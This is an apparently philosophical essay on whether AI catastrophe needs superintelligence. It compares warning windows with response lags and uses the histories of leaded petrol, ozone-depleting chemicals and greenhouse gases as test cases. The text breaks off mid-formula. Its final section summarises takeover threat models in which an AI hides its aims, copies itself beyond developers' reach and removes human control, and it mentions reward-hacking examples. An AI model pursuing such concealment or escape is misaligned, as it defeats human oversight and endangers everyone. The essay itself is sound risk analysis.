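# Does catastrophe from advanced AI require a superintelligence?

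## The rate argument and the reply from accelerating technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a global catastrophe in more than one way. The best-known scenario is takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against their will. Most accounts of takeover feature a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Some people go further and hold that AI could not cause a global catastrophe in any other way. They argue that pollution and other unintended harms build up over decades, which gives people time to notice and respond. To become a catastrophe, a harm has to develop faster than people can respond or defeat their response, and on this view either would take a mind far more intelligent than ours.

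Others reply that technology is speeding up, that some harms are already fast, and that societies can lose the ability to respond. The warning window is the time between the first clear warning of a harm and the point at which nobody can reverse it. The response lag is the time from the same warning to measures that stop the harm. When the lag is shorter than the window, people act in time. A superintelligence could make the lag longer than the window, but so could other things.

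### Which catastrophe, and which superintelligence

A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being across the world, from which recovery may be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished the two by how many people a disaster affects and how badly. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them for good. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer, a conventional world war and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as global but endurable risks, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this threshold for existential risk as needlessly high because it excludes mass suffering on a planetary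 scale.

The claim that catastrophe requires a superintelligence is much easier to defend for existential catastrophe than for global catastrophe. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, with no intelligence behind it. If AI helped to cause something of that size, the result would be a global catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the AI would need to be superintelligent to help.

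Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the definitions in use and finds that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. She wants to include a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come sooner. She also counts the arrival of a world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. So recovery after a point of no return must be very unlikely, but it need not be impossible.

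Another of Greaves's examples poses a bigger problem for anyone who relies on early warning. Powerful AI technology makes a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else goes on organising a resistance. Greaves prefers to date the catastrophe to the takeover rather than to the day the public finds out. In such a case, the chance to prevent it has passed before anyone outside the regime gets a clear warning.

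"Superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Suppose millions of AI systems run most firms, laboratories and ministries, each about as good as a competent professional in its own trade. None of them fits the definition alone, but together they might outperform any human organisation, and one could call them a collective superintelligence. If the word covers that case, the claim that catastrophe requires a superintelligence becomes nearly trivial, since almost any global AI disaster would involve many capable systems. The reasoning about speed would also no longer apply, because it needs an adversary that can anticipate people's countermeasures, and an economy has no plan to defeat anyone. The claim is substantive only if a superintelligence is one agent, or a set of copies that act as one, so the word has that meaning from here on.

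### The rate argument

In numbered form the argument runs as follows:

1. Harms with no intelligent adversary behind them, such as pollution, build up slowly.
2. People notice slow harms and check them before they become irreversible.
3. Only a superintelligence could outrun the human response or defeat it.
4. Therefore AI could bring about an existential catastrophe only through a superintelligence.

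This is a reconstruction. Various people have written down parts of it, and most of them would not accept the conclusion.

Bostrom comes near the opening premise when he lists ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He leaves out the build-up of air pollution, the loss of biodiversity and a gradual loss of human fertility because they seem too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. He does not mention their speed. Elsewhere in the paper he does reason from speed. He sets aside the idea that people might slowly evolve to be less intelligent, because human evolution takes so long that other developments will have made the issue moot. He also hopes that people will have the technology to counteract runaway global warming before it gets truly dangerous.

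The closest match to the second premise is a remark by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, which a commenter quotes under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong. Adams wrote that whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming, "we find a way to ...". His examples were global nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil, the debt of the United States, and Malthus's prediction of famine. *Sleepwalk bias* makes a weaker claim. It argues that forecasters too often expect humanity to sleepwalk into disaster, because they find it easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act against it, and because they blur predicting a disaster with warning of one. This is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than the forecasters, but it does not guarantee that people will always act in time.

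*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a version of the argument that is more directly about AI. It argues that an AI could survive without humans only in a fully automated economy, and that the path to such an economy is long. Each major step along it would give people a natural point at which to intervene, so they would know in advance when the danger was becoming credible. Yet the paper's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the rate argument's. Its writers think extinction by a superintelligence is extremely unlikely, but that AI could play a part in millions of deaths, for instance if somebody built it into autonomous nuclear strike systems. They think such an accident is more likely with a flawed and not very intelligent system.

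The third premise has the least support. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that writers have traditionally tied existential risk to AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, but she also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the view that extreme abilities in a narrow field could suffice. The argument also moves from harms with no intelligent adversary straight to superintelligence, omitting less capable adversaries such as a terrorist with an engineered virus or either side in a nuclear war. Bostrom included both dangers in his list of sudden extinction risks, ranked roughly by probability, and placed nuclear war above a badly programmed superintelligence. If AI gives ordinary people the means to cause harm faster than others can respond, the third premise is false.

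### Do people check slow harms?

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Several readers of *Sleepwalk bias* objected to Adams's list. They argued that Malthus only predicted what would happen if population grew without limit, and that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, which doesn't show people foreseeing a disaster and averting it. Another reader gave examples of people wasting the time they had, including the diplomatic crisis of 1914, which lasted more than a month, and the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours to sink while lifeboats left half empty. These examples don't establish how often people fail. As one commenter pointed out, that would require a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, which is hard to collect.

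A more systematic reason for doubt comes from the Wilson Center, a policy research institute in Washington, which describes "slow problems", in which small, barely noticeable changes add up over decades or generations. Political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average and give such problems low priority, if they notice them at all. News media pay little attention until the change passes a tipping point and many people die. If this is right, people have time to respond to slow change but feel little pressure to do so.

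In *Blindsided by Change*, Olson and Rejeski (2017) class acid rain and ozone depletion as threats that emerged fairly rapidly, and climate change and species extinction as slow ones. Acid rain and ozone depletion are two of the standard success stories of environmental policy. If they were comparatively quick, they are poor evidence for Adams's rule that people deal well with slow harms. They may show only that people deal well with harms that emerge quickly enough to alarm a sitting government but slowly enough to give it time to act.

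Bostrom raises two further problems with arguing from past survival. People learned to manage danger by trial and error, and an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. A species' survival is also weak evidence of its resilience, because no observers remain wherever the species died out. This second point has limited force against premise 2, because it applies only to disasters that would have removed the observers. A slow harm that ruined a continent would have left many people to record it.

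### The reply from accelerating technology

Even a perfect record would come from a world in which harm spread at a certain speed, and people who reply to the rate argument say that technology raises that speed. A chemical plant takes years to build and its products take years to spread, while software can go from one computer to a million as fast as the network allows. Richards and colleagues grant this for the digital world, where copying is nearly instantaneous, but deny it for the physical world, where robotics has developed far more slowly than AI. How much AI development has sped up is an empirical question.

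Technology speeds up some parts of a response to harm more than others. Better instruments and AI itself can help a good deal with detecting the harm. Governments, or at least a majority of voters or shareholders, then have to agree on what to do. Faster computers do little to speed up agreement, because it depends on people with different interests, on election calendars, and on whether each country trusts the others to keep their word. Enforcement may take longest if it means training inspectors or replacing a generation of equipment.

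Defence can lag behind attack for technical reasons too. Bostrom gives the example of bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves, a still hypothetical form of molecular nanotechnology. He thinks a destructive version would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so a period of vulnerability would probably follow its invention. Foresight might not help much. He notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

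Simple arithmetic makes the disagreement more definite. The model that follows is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented and it comes from no published source. Let a harm double every T years, and let people first notice it clearly when it stands at one thousandth of the irreversible level. To grow a thousandfold it must double log₂(1000) times, or just under ten. The warning window is therefore

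T × log₂(1000) ≈ 10T.

Now suppose that detection is followed by thirty years of study, negotiation and enforcement before the harm stops growing.

| Doubling time | Warning window | Response lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 100 years | 30 years | 70 years to spare |
| 3 years | about 30 years | 30 years | almost no margin |
| 1 year | about 10 years | 30 years | 20 years too late |

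The same institutions appear in every row of the table, equally competent each time and with no adversary, yet they succeed easily in the first row and fail badly in the last.

It also matters which improvement people make. Suppose better monitoring lets them notice the harm at a millionth of the irreversible level instead of a thousandth. That adds only ten doublings, so with a doubling time of one year, the window grows from ten years to twenty and the response still arrives ten years late. For the response to arrive just in time through better monitoring alone, people would have to notice the harm at about a billionth of the irreversible level. But cutting a year from the response lag gains a year whatever the doubling time.

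The model gives the rate argument some support. The outcome depends on the ratio of window to lag, so it doesn't change if technology makes harm and response both five times faster. With a doubling time of ten years, the window is more than three times as long as the lag, so harm has to speed up relative to response by a factor of more than three before people run out of time. Partial measures also help. In the middle row, if a weak agreement after fifteen years lengthens the doubling time from three years to six, the remaining doublings, about five, take thirty years, and the window grows from thirty years to forty-five.

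Much here depends on the assumption of steady doubling. If a harm instead grows by the same amount each year, and people notice it after one year at a thousandth of the irreversible level, they have 999 more years to respond. Some pollution grows roughly this way, which may be why pollution makes the rate argument look so plausible. A harm that arrives all at once leaves no time to respond. Each harm has to be examined separately to find out how it grows.

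### Four ways to run out of time

A harm can be fast from the start, as a nuclear exchange would be. Technology can also speed up a harm that used to be slow, moving it from the top row of the table to the bottom one. The ability to respond can weaken while the harm grows, because institutions lose money, trust or competent staff, so that a thirty-year lag in the response becomes a fifty-year lag. An adversary can also block the response.

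The rate argument allows only for the last of these, and it assumes that the adversary must be superintelligent. A company with a product to protect or a state with a rival to beat can also delay an agreement for years. Even *Sleepwalk bias*, which favors the optimistic view, lists conditions under which people are likely to fail to avoid a disaster. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. Conflict and free-riding may prevent joint action, as in 1914 and on climate change. The problem may also be technically harder than anyone thought. A superintelligence could produce several of these conditions, but all of them can arise without one.

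### Catastrophes that are slow

The harms discussed so far are dangerous because they move too quickly, but an existential catastrophe might also be slow, depending partly on how it is defined. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 described a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the decisive moment of human history at which humanity failed. He denied that a combination of events that is bad in sum would qualify. Kasirzadeh takes this to imply suddenness, and offers the contrasting hypothesis that smaller harms can accumulate until a shock causes collapse.

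Bostrom had already included slow catastrophes when he sorted existential risks into four groups in 2002. A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches "posthumanity", his word for a technologically transformed successor to present-day humanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or nearly disappeared. His main example of a whimper is evolutionary competition that erodes human values over a very long time.

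Bostrom does not expect a process of that length to leave a long warning window. Near-term choices may decide whether civilisation goes down such a track, and once the competition is under way it could be difficult or impossible to halt, so perhaps the only workable remedy is to prevent it from starting. The harm may take millennia, but the chance to prevent it may end within a few decades, before much harm is visible. This removes some of the apparent conflict with Ord, because a slow decline can still have a decisive moment near its beginning. But it counts against the second premise, which assumes that people have a long time to reverse a slow harm.

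In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) concedes even more to the rate argument but still argues that AI could cause catastrophe. He assumes "a human-comprehensible pace of change", which rules out radical transformation over weeks, days or hours. AI speeds up social and technological change, and people suffer because they fail to adapt, but they can still engage with what is happening, if only with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. He also assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI agent pursues a goal insatiably, which excludes the usual takeover scenario. Bales argues that separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, could still make one another so much worse that together they destroy humanity's long-term potential.

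He claims that this is plausible enough to deserve study, given his assumptions, not that it is likely, and he deliberately sets aside ways AI might strengthen defences. Still, his scenario points to a gap in the rate argument, which takes harms one at a time even though they compete for the same legislators, experts and public attention. Suppose three harms begin together, each has a warning window of seventy years and needs thirty years of work, and governments can manage only one at a time. Any one of them alone would leave forty years to spare. Taken in turn, they come under control after thirty, sixty and ninety years, so the last is twenty years too late.

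## Pollution: lead, ozone and greenhouse gases

Pollution is the example used to support the rate argument, so the argument should hold for pollution if it holds anywhere. Its first two premises are that harms with no adversary behind them build up slowly, and that people notice slow harms and curb them in time. The histories of leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases provide dates for testing both premises.

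### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead improved the performance of petrol engines, according to the American broadcaster Michigan Public (2021). Refiners began adding it to fuel the next year. NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) reports that doctors raised concerns about its toxicity as early as 1924. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales continued. For decades afterwards, industry-funded laboratories did much of the research on lead and health. Independent scientists did not assemble the case against lead until the 1960s and 1970s.

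The journalist Sharon Atieno writes that most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s. That overstates how quickly they acted, since the United States ended sales for road vehicles only in 1996. When the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against the fuel in 2002, more than a hundred countries still used it (117, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*). Algeria, the last of them, used up its supply in July 2021. UNEP estimates in *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat to human and planetary health* (2021) that ending the fuel's use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

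The response lag was therefore 97 years for the world and 72 for the United States. An industry protecting its product delayed the response at first, and governments with other priorities caused much of the later delay. International cooperation was not the obstacle, because a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit itself, whatever its neighbours do. By 2002 the science was settled and dozens of countries had shown that cars run well without lead, but ending its use worldwide took another 19 years.

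Lead also damages the developing brain. Atieno cites studies that suggest a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points in children. For a child who grew up beside a busy road in 1970, the harm became irreversible decades before the world finished responding. The rate argument therefore holds only if "irreversible" means irreversible for civilisation as a whole, where a generation with less lead in its blood replaces the one before. By that measure the harm never became irreversible, so the world responded in time even though it took 97 years.

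### Nine million deaths a year

The standard estimate of pollution's death toll comes from the Lancet Commission on pollution and health, which attributed about nine million premature deaths to pollution in 2015. *Pollution and health* (Fuller, Landrigan and colleagues, 2022) updated the estimate with data for 2019 and found the same total, or one death in six.

Nobody counts these deaths one by one. The data come from the Global Burden of Disease study, whose researchers estimate how much pollution people take in and how much each level of exposure raises the risk of dying from, say, heart disease. They then work out how many deaths would not have happened at the lowest-risk exposure. In the simplest version, if a share p of the population breathes polluted air and this multiplies their risk of death by R, pollution accounts for a fraction

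F = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

of all deaths from that cause. With invented numbers, if half the population has a risk 20 per cent higher, then F = 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on R, which epidemiologists infer by comparing populations that also differ in other ways, so nine million is a rough figure. It may be low for chemicals, few of which anyone has studied well enough to include.

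Air pollution accounts for more than 6.5 million of the deaths, according to AQLI (2022), a University of Chicago project on air quality. The environmental magazine Grist attributes 1.8 million to chemical pollution and nearly 1 million to lead, which people still take in from paint, electronic waste and contaminated spices. Household smoke and dirty water, which are linked to extreme poverty, kill fewer people than they used to. But deaths from other pollution, such as fine particles in outdoor air, have risen by at least as much.

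This is a problem for the second premise, because people have noticed pollution and had ample time to act, yet the annual death toll hasn't changed. At nine million deaths a year, pollution kills 3 per cent of the world's population in about 26 years, which matches the low estimate of the share killed by the 1918 influenza. Pollution can therefore reasonably be called a global catastrophe already. Anyone who holds that only a superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe has to explain why pollution doesn't count as one.

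A toll of this size has not threatened civilisation, for reasons that have little to do with how people responded to the pollution. The deaths are spread over every year and every country, and well over a hundred million babies are born annually. Many of the victims are old, and most die of heart disease, strokes and lung disease, which hospitals already treat every day. Air pollution almost never takes a large share of a city's nurses and drivers off work in the same month, as a pandemic can. It also doesn't spread from person to person, so a bad year does not make the next one worse. Civilisation would survive any harm with these properties even if people did very little about it.

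### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is the best case for the rate argument, because people stopped the harm by treaty. Manufacturers began to produce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s and came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents. CFCs looked ideal because they are stable and not poisonous. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains that the stability was a problem because the molecules last for many decades, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reactions intact, so it can destroy another.

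Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this warning in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans after 1978, but other uses grew, and world production stayed at about a million tonnes a year until 1990. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that a hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. According to the press release for the Nobel Prize that Rowland and Molina shared with Paul Crutzen, negotiations over CFCs had no real urgency before that. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and later amendments ended CFC production in industrial countries by 1996.

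The 1974 warning identified the right chemical but not where or how fast the ozone would be lost. Solomon (1999) recalls that the early theory considered only reactions between gases, leaving out those on ice, and put the losses in the distant future. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen 2004) explains that most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that don't destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, ice particles form below about −80 °C, and the two compounds react with each other on the particles' surfaces, releasing chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy almost all the ozone at the affected heights within a few weeks.

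Crutzen adds that this loss grows with the square of the concentration of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. The concentration grew by more than 4 per cent a year for a long time, so the loss grew by about 8 per cent a year. At those rates the concentration doubles in about 18 years and the loss in about 9. Someone who tracked only the concentration would have thought there was twice as much time to respond as there was. Stratospheric chlorine is now about six times its natural level, which makes the loss about 36 times as great. Pollution that builds up slowly can therefore cause harm that accelerates, even if factories keep operating as before.

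The treaty worked. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from the 2022 assessment, and the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The treaty came 13 years after the 1974 warning and 2 years after the discovery of the hole. Industrial countries ended CFC production 22 years after the warning and 11 years after the discovery.

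### The world without a treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year without limits. Their model combined the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and absorption of sunlight. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, and the polar holes lasted all year. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where much of humanity lives.

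In the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell to nearly zero by 2058. The build-up of chemicals had slowly changed the circulation of the air and cooled the region until the ozone-destroying reactions seen in Antarctica could start there too. Measurements of ozone in that layer would have shown no decline for decades, and the collapse would then have taken about five years.

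The simulation assumes that nobody ever responded, so it isn't evidence of how likely that was. Long before 2053, a hole over Antarctica and falling ozone elsewhere would have given people cause for alarm. The simulation also assumes that production grew by 3 per cent, whereas it was flat between 1974 and 1990, although that was partly because the United States had banned CFC spray cans. The model does show that a pollutant could have caused worldwide harm within a lifetime without an adversary behind it.

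### How much was luck

*Global Change and the Earth System* (Steffen, Sanderson and colleagues, 2004) lists several fortunate circumstances surrounding the ozone hole. Scientists already understood a good deal about the stratosphere because they had studied the likely effects of supersonic aircraft. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone carefully for many years, so the trend stood out. Few people lived in the regions that lost the most ozone. The book also notes that the damage is reversible, though slowly.

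The discovery was partly luck. Science in School (2014) describes how Shanklin drew a graph for an open day in 1983 to show visitors that ozone levels were the same as twenty years before. This was true of overall levels, but he noticed that the springtime values looked lower each year. In an autobiographical chapter of Crutzen and Brauch (2016), *Paul J. Crutzen*, Crutzen calls the outcome "a close call". He argues that if Farman's group had given up its measurements in that harsh place, governments might have felt far less urgency, and a second hole might have opened in the north.

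I would not call all of this luck if the word is to mean anything.

Crutzen writes in the same chapter that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom, because it needs no ice to become active. Other chemists put the figure nearer fifty. He thinks that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s", probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He points out that nobody had worried about either element in the atmosphere before 1974.

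Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so industry was unlikely to choose it for every refrigerator and spray can. Manufacturers did make bromine compounds for fire extinguishers, but bromine reached the stratosphere only in parts per trillion, while chlorine reached it in parts per billion. Industry chose chlorine because of its price, not because it did less damage to ozone, so it was an accident that the choice was also the safer one.

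The example also shows that a harm can grow slowly and still leave people almost no time to respond. The rate argument conflates the speed of growth with the time to respond. In Crutzen's alternative history, the chemicals still build up over decades, from the 1930s to the 1970s. But the warning window opens only when somebody has a clear warning, and by then the hole would already have been everywhere.

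### Greenhouse gases

People have burned coal on an industrial scale since the late eighteenth century. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he rather welcomed the prospect. The first warning arguably came in 1965, when scientific advisers told the US president that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published its first assessment in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country is expected to submit a plan but chooses its own target.

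Sixty-one years after the 1965 warning, global greenhouse gas emissions are still rising. They grew by 2.3 per cent in 2024, to the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UNEP figures reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so its harm outlasts the emissions. Smoke over a city clears within days once the chimneys stop, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted. When emissions reach zero, the temperature roughly stops rising, but it doesn't fall back, and the seas go on rising as the deep ocean warms and ice melts. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over thirty years, starting today, the world would still emit as much as it would in fifteen years at today's rate. The warning window for such a harm therefore closes earlier than the damage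 suggests, by however long it takes to rebuild power stations, steelworks and farms.

CFCs also persist, so the Antarctic ozone hole will last seventy years longer than the CFC factories did. But CFCs leave the air within a century or so, and their substitutes worked in the same fridges. Fossil fuels are harder to replace because they power most of the world economy.

The response to climate change has still had some effect. Dawn reports that the world was on course for about 4 °C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8 °C over this century under current policies, down from 3.1 °C in the previous year's report. If countries carry out their pledges in full, it projects 2.3 to 2.5 °C, down from 2.6 to 2.8 °C. But Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, quote the head of UNEP as saying that the latest national plans "barely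 move the needle".

None of these numbers is a worst case. In 2021 the IPCC judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely warm the Earth by between 2 °C and 5 °C in the long run, so the same emissions could do much more harm than in the central projection. Jos Lelieveld, Crutzen's successor as director in Mainz, writes in his foreword to Crutzen and Brauch's book that tipping points, at which the Earth system switches to another and perhaps very undesirable state, "cannot be excluded". Toby Ord guessed in 2020 that climate change had about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. That is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but I know of no obvious mechanism by which 3 °C or even 5 °C of warming would kill everyone. Serious worldwide harm short of extinction is much easier to foresee. At least 70 per cent of coral reefs die at 1.5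 °C of warming and 99 per cent at 2 °C, and the share of people exposed to extreme heat more than doubles between the two.

### Comparing the response lags

| | Leaded petrol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1922 | 1930s | late 1700s |
| First warning | 1924 | 1974 | 1965 |
| Scientific agreement | 1970s | late 1980s | about 1990 |
| Binding measures | national limits from the 1970s | US spray-can ban 1978, treaty 1987 | Kyoto Protocol 1997 |
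| End of the source | 2021 | 1996 in industrial countries | not yet |
| Effect so far | over 1.2 million deaths avoided a year | chemicals in decline since about 2000 | projected warming down from about 4 °C to 2.8 °C |
| Response lag | 97 years | 22 years | 61 years so far |

The response to ozone depletion was the quickest of the three, and that case had a sudden, visible shock and cheap substitutes. The lags for lead and carbon were both longer than the hypothetical thirty years that had seemed pessimistic.

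Three famous cases are not a fair sample, since a pollutant that people stop early doesn't become famous. Exhaust from supersonic airliners may be an example. Manufacturers planned fleets of them, and around 1970 Crutzen and others warned that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. Airlines ended up flying only a few Concordes, but high costs and noise were major reasons for that, so it is hard to say how much the warning mattered.

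### The ozone case at ten times the speed

The ozone dates allow a rough test of what happens when a harm speeds up but the institutional response does not. In this test, each stage of the harm in Newman and colleagues' simulation arrives in a tenth of the time after the 1974 warning, and the response keeps its actual dates.

| Event | Years after the warning, real pace | Years after the warning, ten times faster |
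|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the Antarctic hole | 11 | 1.1 |
| 17 per cent of the world's ozone gone | 46 | 4.6 |
| Ozone collapse in the tropics | 84 | 8.4 |
| 67 per cent of the world's ozone gone | 91 | 9.1 |
| Treaty | 13 | 13 |
| End of CFC production in industrial countries | 22 | 22 |

At the real pace, production ends 62 years before the tropical collapse. If the pace were ten times as fast, production would end almost 14 years after the collapse, and the treaty would also come too late.

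This is a little unfair to the diplomats, who moved quickly once the hole was discovered. It is fairer to measure their response from that discovery. The hole then appears after 1.1 years, the treaty follows at 3.1 years and production ends at 12.1 years. The treaty comes before the collapse, but production ends nearly four years after it. Earlier cuts in production might close that gap, but chlorine in the stratosphere kept rising for a few years after 1996 because the gas takes time to get there.

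The exercise leaves out a lot. A harm that developed ten times faster would frighten people sooner, and they might skip years of argument. Faster industry might also develop substitutes sooner. But scientists took about two years to explain the ozone hole, and they can observe an Antarctic spring only once a year, however fast the chemistry is.

Doing the same damage in a tenth of the time is also physically implausible. Factories would have had to make about ten million tonnes of CFCs a year at the start instead of one million, and then increase output by 34 per cent a year instead of 3. No chemical industry grows that fast for long, because it takes time to build plants and sell refrigerators. Pollution is slow largely because it comes from heavy equipment, and this protects people whether or not their governments are competent. Humanity has survived slow, diffuse harms despite responding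 late, sometimes by most of a century. That record is some reason to expect it to survive similar harms, but it provides little reassurance about a harm that can spread without factories.

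## Takeover by a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an exception to the rate argument because an intelligent adversary could act against the people trying to stop it. Carbon dioxide can't resist efforts to cut emissions, although oil companies can lobby against a carbon tax. The best-known case for expecting such an adversary is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in his review of the book that their claim is about a superintelligence built with methods like today's. Their argument doesn't apply if progress stops short of superintelligence.

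### From a capable system to loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system by running it on tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This can go wrong even in a game. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned to steer in circles collecting points in a boat race instead of trying to win, because its developers had chosen the wrong score. Another system learned to collect shields against monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Its score was sensible, but its training had not covered enough situations.

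Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give far more capable systems strange goals that nobody intended. A system has a goal in this sense if it steers towards some outcome and changes its methods when something gets in the way. They also hold the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goal can vary independently. In *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes. It could do very well on an ethics exam and still choose whichever action yields the most cubes.

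Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system will usually make more cubes, or prove more theorems, if it stays in operation, has more resources and faces less interference, so one can predict some of its behaviour without knowing its final goal.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe fairly simple steps from there to loss of control. The system avoids alarming anyone until copies of it are running where its developers can't reach them. It acquires its own supply chains, with help from people who don't know what they are working on. Then it removes humanity's ability to interfere, including by building a rival superintelligence, and uses the world's resources for its own ends. It would have reason to do this even without hating people, if living, free humans didn't serve its goals.

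They expect a superintelligence to prefer fast plans, because a slow plan has more chances to fail. For illustration, if a plan against humanity had a 5 per cent risk of discovery each year, it would stay secret for T years with probability 0.95^T. That is 95 per cent for one year, about 60 per cent for ten and 0.6 per cent for a hundred. This assumes that haste doesn't make the plan easier to discover. If rushing the one-year plan raised its risk to 50 per cent, the ten-year plan would be safer.

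In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before somebody creates it. After that, a warning would come too late, even if the system had not yet harmed anyone. They think that screening orders for synthetic DNA or securing the internet would help little, because a superintelligence would find another route, probably one nobody can anticipate. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because no proposed defence could count as evidence against it.

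Philosophers have questioned several steps in this argument. Bales and his co-authors report Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might not be able to control its successor's goals. Eric Drexler thinks developers can build very capable systems that have no goals in the relevant sense. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, so a truly intelligent system might drop a pointless or murderous one. Bales and his co-authors reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals.

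Ben Goertzel's objection seems more serious. Safety depends on the goals that future systems will have, and "almost any goal" includes countless goals that no company would train. Instrumental convergence is a strong reason for alarm if training leaves a system's goals close to arbitrary, but a much weaker one if training gets them roughly right. Researchers disagree about which is more likely. Some expect extinction by default, Joe Carlsmith has put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, and others doubt that the risk is significant.

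### Blocking the response

Unlike pollution, such an adversary could foresee and block the human response, invent new means of harm, and keep power stations and chip factories running after people are gone. The rate argument works only if at least one of these abilities is both necessary for catastrophe and impossible for anything less than a superintelligence.

Adversaries less capable than a superintelligence can block a response for decades, as the makers of leaded petrol did, but defeating every government on Earth is harder. However, exceptional ability is only one of three routes to power that Bales and colleagues describe. AI systems could also gain power by being very numerous, or because people give it to them, for instance when an army lets software control its drones.

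Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, makes the case from numbers. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes an amount C and running one copy for a year takes an amount c, then the computers that trained it can afterwards supply

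N = C / c

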